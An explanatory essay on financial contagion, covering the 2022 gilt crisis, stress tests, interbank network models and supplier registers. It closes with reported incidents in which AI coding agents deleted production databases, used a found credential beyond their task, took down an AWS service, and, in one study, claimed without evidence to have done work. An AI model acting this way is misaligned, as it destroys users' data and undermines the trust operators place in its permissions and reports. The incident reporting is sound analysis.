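By 12 January 2023 the Bank of England had sold all the gilts it bought during the crisis, as Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) report in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*. The Bank had reversed its intervention within four months, but funds that had sold gilts at the lowest prices could not buy them back at those prices.

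### How much of the fall the selling caused

Both the tax cuts and the forced sales lowered gilt prices. To separate the two effects, Pinter and colleagues compared price changes within the same hour for gilts of nearly the same maturity, where LDI funds had held more of one than the other before the crisis. News about government borrowing should affect two such gilts about equally, so any extra fall in the one that LDI funds held more of is probably due to their selling. This extra fall peaked at 6.87% and had disappeared by the end of October, which also suggests that the sellers needed cash and weren't acting on better information than other investors had.

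The researchers roughly estimated from this comparison that LDI selling caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices. The true share may be higher, since the comparison misses any effect of the selling that lowered all gilt prices equally.

If selling caused half of the fall, the total was twice the initial shock, which means a propagation ratio of 0.5 in the formula 1/(1 − r). The ratio can't have been constant. If every fund restored its leverage by selling, r would equal (L − 1)A multiplied by the fractional fall in price for each pound sold, where A is now the value of all the funds' gilts. Average leverage rose from below 2 to 2.8, which nearly doubles L − 1, and each pound sold moved the price further as buyers withdrew. The ratio could therefore have averaged 0.5 and still been above 1 on the Tuesday evening, when the Bank feared a spiral that would not stop by itself.

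### A coupling without a contract

Two LDI funds can manage money for different pension schemes, borrow from different banks and never deal with each other, yet hold the same gilt. When one sells, the price falls, and the other fund's bank demands more collateral. This is a fire sale, in which forced selling lowers prices and so forces other holders to sell. A record of every contract would link each fund to its own bank and pension schemes, but not to the other fund.

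The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2022. LDI funds with a single client could raise cash more easily than pooled funds, but some of them sold gilts too, which worsened the pooled funds' position. The selling was also concentrated. Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis* reports that Pinter (2023), *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, found that firms with larger repo and derivatives positions sold more gilts and that three firms accounted for 70% of LDI sales.

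A list of who owned which gilts would have shown that the funds held some of the same bonds, but not whether this was dangerous. Investors all over the world own the same bonds and usually do each other no harm. The danger depends on how much the owners have borrowed, how quickly they can raise cash and who is willing to buy from them. The Bank of England's data gave it only a partial view of how much such funds had borrowed.

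### What the 2018 test left out

The general danger was known before the 2022 crisis. In its report on the 2018 test, the Bank of England (2018) described how investors short of cash might have to sell assets, lowering prices and causing losses for others. A year earlier, the retailer Next had told the Bank that higher interest rates might force LDI funds to sell, though its contact considered the risk relatively low.

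The test looked at whether the pension schemes that used derivatives most could meet margin calls on interest rate derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on interest rates, if rates suddenly rose by 100 basis points. The Bank concluded that most investors of the kinds it had examined seemed to have enough liquid assets and that the risk of forced sales was "currently limited". It also warned that supervisors lacked some of the data they needed.

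In 2022 the yield on 30-year UK government bonds rose by 130 basis points in three trading days. Cunliffe put the rise at 160 in "just a few days". He emphasised in his letter that this far exceeded anything in the historical record, and that other stress tests had also assumed a rise of at most 100. That is a fair defence of the 100-point assumption, but it does not explain the failure very well, for two reasons.

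LDI managers gave their £50 billion warning on the Monday, when the yield had risen by little more than 80 basis points since Friday morning. The total rise of 130 or 160 basis points also includes the effect of the funds' own selling. If that selling caused half the rise, the outside shock was about 65 to 80 basis points, smaller than the one the Bank had tested.

The test's omissions seem to have mattered more. It covered derivatives but not repo, which accounted for about 80% of the roughly £66 billion in margin calls before the Bank stepped in (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023, *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis*). It checked whether the schemes had enough assets, but the difficulty in 2022 was getting the money to the funds in time. As the Bank described it, the test also treated the rise in interest rates as given, so forced sales in the test could not push yields higher.

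The same test with a shock of 160 basis points might well have produced another reassuring result, because the schemes had so many assets. A test that included the missing links and used a shock of 100 basis points would have been more likely to reveal the problem, though this is uncertain because the funds were in a different position in 2018. By September 2022, the 30-year gilt yield had been rising all year, from about 1.2% in January.

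Regulators have since addressed both the size of the shock and the delay in supplying collateral. They now expect LDI funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in gilt yields of around 250 basis points, and pension schemes to be able to deliver more within five days.

### Asking fifty firms the same question

In June 2023 the Bank launched the system-wide exploratory scenario, which it called the first exercise of its kind in the world. The Bank asked firms what they would do in a given shock and then checked whether their plans were compatible, whereas ordinary stress tests assess whether each firm would survive.

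About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. The participants covered more than 90% of the leveraged LDI market. The Bank tested them against a hypothetical geopolitical crisis lasting ten working days, in which gilt yields rose by 115 basis points, corporate bonds fell sharply and a hedge fund went bankrupt. The rise in gilt yields was slightly smaller than in 2022, but this time the Bank was also looking for knock-on effects.

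According to the Bank of England's web page *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the first round began in November 2023. Firms calculated their losses and margin calls day by day and reported how they would respond. The Bank added up the answers, adjusted for firms that had not taken part and looked for contradictions. It then told the participants what it had found, worsened the scenario's conditions in the corporate bond and repo markets, and asked whether they would change their plans.

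The Bank of England (2024) published the results that November. Investors other than banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls but sold only £4.7 billion of gilts, whereas LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. Most met the calls by handing over gilts from their larger reserves. The gilt market coped only narrowly, since another £0.5 billion of sales of long-dated gilts would have used up what banks were willing to buy without charging more for the risk.

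The exercise revealed several wrong expectations. More than half of the fund managers counted on borrowing more through repo in an emergency. The banks' answers implied that, for over a third of these managers, every participating bank would have refused at least one of their funds. The banks had the money, but they worried about which clients might fail next. Each bank's caution was sensible, and each manager's plan would have worked if no other manager had needed to borrow more at the same time. Firms also misjudged the extra collateral clearing houses would demand. The median estimate among the clearing houses' members was nine times too high, because they had extrapolated from earlier crises.

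Firms predicted each other's actions much better where they had agreed on them in advance. For example, LDI managers now often have standing instructions from pension schemes about which assets to sell when a fund needs cash. Those instructions made gilts safer but shifted the pressure to corporate bonds, which created a new coupling between the two markets. Many schemes would have sold corporate bonds at any price while insurers and banks were selling them too. In the first round, sell orders worth about £3 billion would have found no buyer at the set prices. In the second, after the Bank had lowered the prices, the figure was about £2 billion.

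The Bank says the results are not a forecast. Firms reported what they thought they would do, and traders in a real panic may act differently. The exercise also used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but by the time the report came out they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their lending to hedge funds by 10%, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more in gilts, enough to more than double the sales in the exercise and exhaust the banks' willingness to buy.

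### Proposals for AI stress tests

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January 2026. The committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach and urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, to run stress tests for market shocks set off by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). Neither was running AI-specific tests of markets or cyber security at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

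The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In its reply, the Bank rejects the "wait and see" charge but agrees that stress tests and scenarios are valuable for understanding AI (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Bank was working out how AI might affect the economy and markets so that its wider stress tests, including system-wide ones, would cover a range of outcomes. It was also adding AI to tests of how firms withstand cyberattacks and breakdowns, and using simulations with foreign counterparts to study when AI trading agents might all act the same way at once and worsen a crisis.

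The programme is substantial, but the letter gives no date for a market stress test that includes AI agents. The Bank saw no need to hurry because firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that threatened the whole financial system. It added that the risk was likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". Its Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

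Agents are easier to test than people in one respect, because a tester can put an agent through the same simulated crisis a thousand times and record what it does, whereas a fund manager can only predict how the firm would behave. But the results apply only to that version of the model, with those instructions and permissions. The Bank's findings about hedge funds no longer held a year later, and a firm can replace its model in an afternoon. By the time a year-long exercise produces its final report, it could be describing agents that nobody uses any more.

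Repeating the test before every update would help, provided it includes other firms' agents. An agent whose sales do no harm when it is simulated alone may do harm if twenty firms run the same model and all sell the same bond. Updating one firm's agent can also make other firms' test results out of date, because their agents would now be responding to different sales. Firms would have to give a regulator access to their current agents, much as they gave the Bank their plans.

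Some findings, such as how many gilts banks can hold and how long a pension scheme needs to raise cash, would last longer because they concern the market and not the agents. A regulator could combine these with the deliberately pessimistic assumption that every agent sells as much as its permissions allow. ERCOT's guidance takes a similar approach to data centres whose settings are in doubt. The result would stay valid when a firm changes its model, as long as the firm enforces the same selling limits outside the model. The limits might have to be very strict, because in the Bank's exercise banks would have bought only another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts on the same terms. Even that figure could change if banks let agents decide what to buy.

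## How far financial contagion can be bounded when exposures are missing

The gilt funds of 2022 harmed each other without owing each other anything. Contagion can also spread through debts between banks, because a bank that isn't repaid may be unable to repay its own lenders. Supervisors often know how much each bank has lent to and borrowed from other banks in total, but not which bank owes which. Economists have worked out fairly precisely how much supervisors can infer about this kind of contagion from those totals.

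### Working out who can pay

Much of the research starts from a model that Eisenberg and Noe published in 2001. In the model, each bank has loans to other banks and outside assets such as mortgages and cash. It owes money to other banks and to outsiders such as depositors. A bank must pay its debts before its owners get anything. If it can't pay in full, it hands over everything it has, and every creditor receives the same percentage of what it is owed.

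Take three banks, A, B and C. Each has outside assets of 60 and has lent 25 to each of the other two, so its assets are 110. Each owes 50 to the other banks and 50 to depositors, which leaves a net worth of 10. Now A loses 55 of its outside assets. What A can pay depends on what B and C pay A, which in turn depends on what A pays them. The way out is to assume that everyone pays in full and then correct the assumption:

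1. If B and C pay in full, A has 5 + 50 = 55 and pays 55% of its debts.
2. B and C each receive 13.75 from A instead of 25. Each now has 98.75 and owes 100, so they fail too.
3. A therefore receives slightly less than step 1 assumed and pays slightly less, which again reduces what B and C can pay.

The corrections shrink, and the payments settle at 54 for A and 98 each for B and C. Economists call such a set a clearing vector. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022) proves that every system of this kind has exactly one, so anyone who knows all the debts can calculate who fails. The result relies on the convention that nobody pays anything if no firm has outside money.

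Now change only who owes whom. A owes its 50 to B, B owes 50 to C, and C owes 50 to A. Every bank's totals are the same as before, but the outcome is different:

| Outside loss at A | Loans spread evenly | Loans in a ring |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | A fails | A fails |
| 40 | A fails | A and B fail |
| 55 | A, B and C fail | A and B fail |

A supervisor with only the totals could not tell which column applied. Neither arrangement is always safer, because spreading the loans protects B against a moderate loss at A but exposes C to a large one.

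### A limit that needs no map

The totals are still enough to set a limit, as Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, showed in a paper that a journal published in 2015. Their limit uses three facts about the bank that suffers the loss: its net worth w, its outside assets c, and the share β of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions. They assume that only this bank suffers an outside loss, X, and that no bank had failed beforehand. Choose any group of other banks, with a combined net worth of W. The probability that the loss makes all of them fail is at most

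P(X ≥ w + W/β).

The bank's own net worth absorbs the first part of the loss, and only a share β of the remaining shortfall falls on other financial institutions. For the whole group to fail, that amount has to use up the net worth of every bank in it.

In the example, w is 10 and β is 0.5. For any arrangement of loans with the same totals, A therefore has to lose at least 10 + 10/0.5 = 30 before B can fail, and at least 10 + 20/0.5 = 50 before B and C can both fail. These minimums can't be raised, because in the ring B fails as soon as A loses more than 30, and with evenly spread loans B and C both fail as soon as A loses more than 50.

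Some contagion is impossible because a bank can't lose more outside assets than it has. A bank's losses cannot make every bank in a group default if the group's combined net worth, W, is greater than wβ(λ − 1), where λ is c/w. Glasserman and Young call wβ(λ − 1) the contagion index. For A it is 10 × 0.5 × 5 = 25, so if B and C had had a combined net worth of more than 25, A could not have made both default, even by losing all its outside assets.

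They estimated the index for large European banks from 2011 stress test results. Among the 50 largest, β(λ − 1) averaged 3.2. A typical bank therefore could not make a group fail if the group's combined net worth was more than 3.2 times the bank's own, unless losses also spread in some other way.

The limit can be calculated without knowing which banks lent to which, but it still requires accurate totals. The published data did not include β, so Glasserman and Young assumed that each bank owed other banks as much as they owed it. This assumption probably matters little for the largest banks. For example, Glasserman and Young compared the chance that BNP Paribas would bring down Deutsche Bank and HSBC with the chance that all three would fail through separate losses. Given their assumptions about the losses, contagion is certain to be less likely as long as BNP's β is below about 86%, and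 they estimated it to be 4.6%. An error would matter more in a closer case. If A in the example owed other banks 60% of its debts instead of 50%, B could fail after a loss of 27 instead of 30.

Glasserman and Young also limited the average damage. They compared expected losses in a network with those of the same banks without any links between them. Let β⁺ be the highest β of any bank, and let δ be the highest probability that a bank's outside losses wipe out its net worth. The links then raise expected losses by at most

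δ/(1 − β⁺).

If β⁺ is 0.43, their estimate for the European banks, and δ is 1%, this is 1.75%. The formula is closely related to the one for average cascade size, with β⁺ in place of the propagation ratio.

The 1.75% limit assumes a δ of 1%, which describes fairly calm times. If some banks had a 20% chance of failing, the limit would be 35%. The proof also requires losses to have an increasing failure rate, which roughly means that once a loss has passed a certain size, one should not expect it to grow by more than the average loss. Heavy-tailed losses, like the blackouts on the western North American grid, break this condition. The proof does allow many banks to suffer losses at once, for instance because they made similar investments outside the network.

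The basic model ignores bankruptcy costs. It assumes that creditors share everything a failed bank has left, losing nothing to legal fees or delay. Glasserman and Young's extension adds a cost γ for each unit that a failed bank can't pay. At γ = 0.5, which they consider large, the limit rises from 1.75% to 4.2%. At γ = 1.2, the same calculation gives about 41%, because (1 + γ)β⁺ is then about 0.95. As with cascades, a modest error has a large effect when the ratio is already close to 1.

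### How small errors about contracts grow

In 2016 Battiston, Caldarelli, Roukny, May and Stiglitz found that small errors about individual contracts can produce large errors in the estimated chance that every bank fails. Battiston (2016) sets out the model in a conference talk, *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*.

The model differs from Eisenberg and Noe's mainly in how much creditors lose when a bank fails. They recover a fixed fraction R of their claims, however narrowly the bank failed. When B ended up 2 short of the 100 it owed, its creditors lost 2%, but they would have lost 40% with R fixed at 60%.

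Battiston compares three arrangements of three banks. In the star, one bank has lent to the other two. In the chain, one bank has lent to a second, which has lent to a third. In the ring, the third has also lent to the first. To see how an error grows, suppose that each bank has outside assets worth 20 times its net worth, and that their value changes by anything from −10% to +10%, with every change equally likely and independent of the others. Banks that lend to other banks have lent three times their net worth. An analyst believes that creditors will recover 60%, but they will actually recover 40%. Battiston's formulas then give these chances that all three banks fail:

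| Arrangement | Analyst's estimate | Actual chance | Actual chance relative to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3.4% | 4.4% | 1.3 times |
| Chain | 7.6% | 12.3% | 1.6 times |
| Ring | 16.6% | 34.3% | 2.1 times |

The same mistake affects one bank in the star, two in the chain and three in the ring, and the errors multiply. According to Battiston, sensitivity increases from star to chain to ring if the ratio of interbank loans to net worth is greater than the ratio of outside assets to net worth, multiplied by the volatility of those assets. In the example, the first value is 3 and the second is 20 × 10% = 2. He considers the condition realistic.

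Complete information would not remove all the uncertainty. If a bank in this ring recovers 60% of the loan when its borrower fails, it still loses 1.2 times its net worth. So even when outside assets barely change, two outcomes are consistent: all three banks survive, or all three fail because their borrowers failed. Stiglitz (2017) points out in a talk that such systems can have several consistent outcomes. Cases where either outcome is possible make up 2.7 percentage points of the 16.6% in the table, and 9.1 points of the 34.3%.

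This seems to contradict Glasserman and Young, who found that the map hardly matters on average. This is partly because they measure expected losses, while Battiston and his co-authors measure the probability of total failure, which can double without changing expected losses much. But the two models also differ in how much creditors lose when a bank fails narrowly. Battiston defends a fixed recovery rate by arguing that liquidating a bank can take months or years, as it did with Lehman Brothers. A fixed rate reasonably describes the first weeks of a crisis, when nobody knows what a claim on a failed bank is worth, but sharing out the remaining assets better describes the final settlement.

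Secrecy can also lead banks to take on more links. Stiglitz argues that if outsiders can't see a bank's links, they judge it by the average of similar-looking banks, so the bank can add links without paying more to borrow.

### Losses that spread without a default

In the basic Eisenberg-Noe model, interbank loans only determine who bears a loss. When A loses 55 and the loans are spread evenly, the owners of the three banks lose 30 and the depositors lose 25. In the ring, the owners lose 26.25 and the depositors 28.75, so the total is still 55. Stiglitz therefore considers such models useless for assessing the consequences of systemic risk unless they include bankruptcy costs. Glasserman and Young count unpaid debts between banks as additional losses, which brings the total to 105 for the even arrangement and 112.5 for the ring. They acknowledge that this is a generous measure of the network's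 effect, which makes their limit of 1.75% more striking.

They do not conclude that contagion is unimportant. They conclude that defaults alone rarely cause much of it, and that large losses require something else, such as fire sales, a general loss of confidence or lenders that stop lending. The evidence on these other channels points to much larger effects:

- The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, attributed about two-thirds of losses from counterparty credit risk in the financial crisis to falls in the market value of claims, and only about one-third to actual defaults.
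- In DebtRank, a model that Battiston helped develop, a bank passes on losses as soon as its own net worth falls. He reports that the network's effects were about as large as the direct ones.
- In the gilt crisis, forced selling by funds that held the same bonds caused at least half of the fall in long-dated gilt prices.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.75%, which is an upper bound on an average over good and bad times, whereas the gilt estimate comes from a single severe crisis. Still, doubling a shock is so much more than adding 1.75% to it that measurement alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A supervisor would probably learn more from finding out which leveraged investors hold the same assets than from mapping every interbank loan.

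A defaulting bank can pass on at most what it fails to pay, so the debts on its balance sheet put a limit on the losses. A seller's accounts don't provide a similar limit for shared holdings. When a fund sells bonds, the loss to other holders depends on how many bonds they own and how far the price falls, which those accounts don't include.

### Guessing the missing loans

Many stress tests need a complete network, so researchers estimate the missing loans from the totals. The two arrangements of A, B and C match two common methods. Maximum entropy spreads the loans as evenly as the totals allow, and minimum density uses as few loans as possible, which here produces a ring.

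Anand, Craig and von Peter (2014), in *Filling in the Blanks*, found that maximum entropy underestimates contagion in stress tests and minimum density overestimates it. They suggest using both to get a range for the true cost. The example fits this finding for a loss of 40 at A, where the even arrangement has one failure and the ring has two. For a loss of 55, however, the even arrangement has more failures than the ring. The range may often contain the true cost in practice, but it is not guaranteed to.

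*The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) is the broadest test of such methods. It tested seven methods on 25 financial markets in 13 jurisdictions, ranging from six Canadian banks with almost every possible link to more than 500 Italian banks with about 1% of possible links. Researchers gave each method only the institutions' totals and compared its results with the real networks on six measures. Because the data were confidential, researchers in each jurisdiction ran the same code on their own data and shared only summary results.

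Among the methods that produce a single network, minimum density was usually best at identifying which institutions had links, while maximum entropy and a related method were better at estimating loan sizes. These two were also best at ranking banks by DebtRank, a measure of how much damage a bank's failure would do. The researchers take this as a sign that contagion in DebtRank depends more on loan sizes than on the pattern of links.

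A correct ranking helps a supervisor decide which banks to watch, but it does not put an upper bound on losses. A method could rank every bank correctly and still underestimate all the losses by half.

Other studies looked at the level of risk, and most found that reconstructions underestimate it. *Reconstruction of financial networks for robust estimation of systemic risk* (Mastromatteo, Zarinelli and Marsili, 2011) found that maximum entropy, which spreads loans evenly, severely underestimates contagion. *Systemic risk analysis in reconstructed economic and financial networks* (2014) found that sparse reconstructions underestimate it too, because of how they assign loan sizes. This conflicts with the finding that minimum density overestimates contagion. *Reconstructing and stress testing credit networks* (Ramadiah, Caccioli and Fricke, 2018) used real data on loans from Japanese banks to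 companies and found that the actual network was in most cases riskier than any of the reconstructions. Researchers therefore largely agree that spreading loans evenly makes a system look too safe, but they disagree on whether sparse methods overestimate or underestimate risk.

To set an upper limit on contagion, it makes more sense to look for the worst network that fits the known facts than the most likely one. Mastromatteo and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this and offer the result as a practical upper bound. They tested it only on artificial data, and the search may miss the worst network because there are so many possible ones. They also found that estimates became more reliable once they knew how densely the banks were connected. A supervisor could estimate this density by asking each bank how many others it lends to, which is easier than collecting data on every loan.

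### Registers of technology suppliers

Financial firms also depend on technology suppliers, and the totals don't help bound losses from those dependencies. A bank may pay a cloud provider a few million euros a year and lose far more if the service stops for a day. Regulators have therefore asked firms to declare their dependencies. Similarly, the size of a change an AI agent makes to a server is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

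The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for information technology services and to record which services support critical or important functions. For those services, the register must also include subcontractors whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity, however far down the supply chain they are. But the firm has to judge which subcontractors meet that test, and it depends on its direct supplier to tell it who they are.

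In a voluntary trial in 2024, about 1,000 firms submitted registers to the European supervisory authorities. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five. This is a fairly good result for a first attempt at a complicated form. The checks can catch an empty field or an invalid company identifier, but not a subcontractor that nobody has listed.

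The first full round, in 2025, led the authorities to designate 19 suppliers as critical that November, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The designation brought all 19 under direct European oversight. Those three names were easy to guess without a register. The register is more useful for showing how many firms use the same supplier for critical functions, which no single firm can see from its own contracts.

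The UK's regime for critical third parties, in force since January 2025, makes suppliers do more of the mapping. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier then has a year to map the people, technology and other companies it needs to provide its important services. This should produce a deeper map than the EU register, because a supplier knows its own subcontractors better than its customers do. But the duty applies only once a supplier is designated, and in January 2026 the Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any.

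Both regimes record contracts better than other dependencies. Two suppliers with no contract between them may still rely on the same data centre. When a supplier won't disclose its supply chain, supervisors could assume in their stress tests that its service fails at the same time as those of its largest competitors, until the supplier shows otherwise.

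## AI agents that deleted live systems, 2025 and 2026

Two small software businesses learned in 2026, after AI agents had deleted their live databases, that the deletions had also removed the backups. In both cases the agent was trying to fix a much smaller problem. A register of suppliers can show that a firm's database runs on Amazon Web Services or Railway, but not that deleting the database also deletes its backups.

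### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing the database behind DataTalks.Club's course platform while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). DataTalks.Club teaches data engineering online, and the platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores.

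Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from written descriptions. An engineer lists the servers, databases and networks that should exist, and Terraform creates them and records each one in a state file. The command "plan" compares the description with the state file and lists the changes needed, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes everything in the state file. Terraform does not search the account for resources that the state file omits. If the state file is missing, Terraform treats every resource in the description as not yet created.

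The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On the evening of 26 February, things went wrong in this order:

1. Grigorev let the agent run "plan" and "apply" on his new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform began building a second copy of everything.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed.
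3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent to use it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the job with the AWS tool and would run "destroy" instead, which it called cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this logical and let it go ahead.

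The command deleted the live database, network and servers, along with the automated backups. It would probably have been safe before the agent unpacked the folder, when the state file should have listed only the duplicates. The old state file from the folder described the live platform, and Terraform used it as the list of things to delete.

The necessary information was split between Grigorev and the agent. The agent had replaced the file, and Grigorev knew what the old one contained. Information was similarly split between the data centres and the utility in Virginia.

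The agent gave Grigorev sound advice on the design, and if he had taken it, the new website's state file would never have listed the course database. About an hour after the work began that evening, the agent ran the command that his design had made dangerous. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands, and he now reviews every plan and runs every command himself.

### PocketOS, April 2026

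Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes booking software for car-rental firms. An AI agent deleted the company's production data. Crane gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* more than 30 hours later, when he still did not know whether he would get the data back.

On 24 April an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that two credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion required a token, a string that serves as a program's password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request containing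 the volume's ID, and Railway's programming interface deleted the live data without requiring confirmation.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. This explanation is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what happened during the task because the agent produced it afterwards and on request. The agent also listed the instructions it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user had not requested.

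Crane and Railway disagree about whether a token's access can be limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one workspace or one project, but he concedes that the setup process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest option gave the broadest access. These limits restrict where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there. Crane needed to manage domains for a live service, so even a token limited to one project might have let the agent delete that service's data. Crane's demand for tokens limited to particular operations is therefore still reasonable even if Railway is right about the options it offered.

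Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. A customer familiar with the website could therefore have wrongly assumed that the agent's deletion was reversible.

### Copies that the owners could not see

Both owners got their data back from copies they had not known about. AWS support confirmed that Grigorev's database and all his snapshots (saved copies) were gone, but then found a snapshot that did not appear in his account. AWS restored the database from it about 24 hours after the deletion. Railway keeps off-site backups in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request made the backups look unavailable on the website. He reports that PocketOS recovered all its data but does not say when.

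Neither owner knew about the link between the database and its ordinary backups, or about the extra copies that later saved their data. They could not have relied on those copies in advance. Grigorev bought a more expensive support contract at midnight to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill.

Only another party could undo either deletion, and some of the harm was permanent. The course platform was offline for about a day while students were working on their final modules. Grigorev mentions no lost homework, but if AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, up to 21 hours of submissions would have been missing.

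PocketOS's clients were working again by the time Crane wrote, using a backup three months old. The 30 hours in press reports therefore seem to be how long recent bookings were missing, not how long the software was down. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The newest clients still existed in the billing system but not in the restored database, and he expected that mismatch to take weeks to fix. The later recovery presumably made much of this work unnecessary, though someone still had to add the bookings taken in the meantime.

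### Amazon and Kiro, December 2025

Amazon accepts that an AI agent was involved in one of its outages but denies that AI caused it. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times article (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that in mid-December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their AWS costs. Kiro concluded that it should "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. The article also reports at least one other outage involving Amazon's AI tools. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper found that the tools had the same permissions as human operators and that nobody else had to approve their changes.

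Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It said in a statement that the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, that no customer contacted the company about it, and that the claim of a second AWS event is "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also told CRN (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that the region was in mainland China and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon considers the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, since the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand.

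The two accounts of the December event are largely compatible. Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the engineer's permissions allowed it to. A person could have made the same mistake, as Amazon argues, but neither Amazon's argument nor the newspaper's sources establish whether a person would have been as likely to. Engineers often delete and recreate cloud environments on purpose, which works well if the written description includes everything the environment needs. Neither side has publicly explained why recreating this one might have taken 13 hours, and Amazon calls the event brief.

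Both sides also have reasons to stress their version. Amazon sells Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use. Some employees had doubts about that push. Outsiders cannot resolve the contradiction over a second event without Amazon's internal report on the December event. After that event, the company began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems, which is a sensible response under either explanation.

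### What 547 reported failures show

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) looked at many more failures. They collected 16,586 problem reports from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures during ordinary use, and 789 remained. Three people then read those and kept 547.

One researcher drafted categories from 185 earlier papers and 118 of the reports. Two more people trained on 100 reports and then labelled small test sets, where they agreed almost perfectly with the first researcher. All three then labelled the remaining reports independently and settled disagreements by discussion. A report could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

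| Label | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *What the agent did* | | |
| Broke a user's instruction or constraint | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed without evidence to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| *What followed* | | |
| System stopped working or worked worse | 411 | 75.1% |
| Data loss | 170 | 31.1% |
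| Security breach | 101 | 18.5% |
| Financial loss | 48 | 8.8% |

The coders attributed 105 of the failures at least partly to agents not checking the system's current state. In one, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes, concluded that a working login process was broken, and proposed to delete and rebuild it. This is the study's closest match to an agent acting on an incomplete map. The study did not count undeclared dependencies separately.

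Al Hasan and Biswas rated 150 reports as critical, which they define as immediate and irreversible harm. One of their examples is a $2,400 bill for an oversized database that an agent had set up and nobody noticed for six months. The scale does not account for who could have undone the harm or how soon, so the 150 reports are not a count of permanent losses. PocketOS's loss, for example, would have looked critical the day after the deletion, but severe and recoverable, the next level on the scale, once Railway had found its backups.

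People rarely file a report when an agent does its job, and they are more likely to complain about lost data than a ten-minute delay. Companies also tend to deal with their failures privately. The study acknowledges these biases and gives no failure rate per task. Bug fixing and system setup accounted for over 65% of the reports, but that could be because people often use agents for these tasks. Likewise, the number of labels per month doubled between June and July 2025, which may reflect more users rather than worse agents.

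### How often agents destroy things

Unlike incident reports, controlled tests can measure how often agents misbehave, though only on tasks that researchers designed. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. In up to 53% of system tasks, they altered the environment without being asked, for example by installing extra software. Each figure is the highest rate for one kind of misbehaviour, and an unwanted installation seldom destroys anything.

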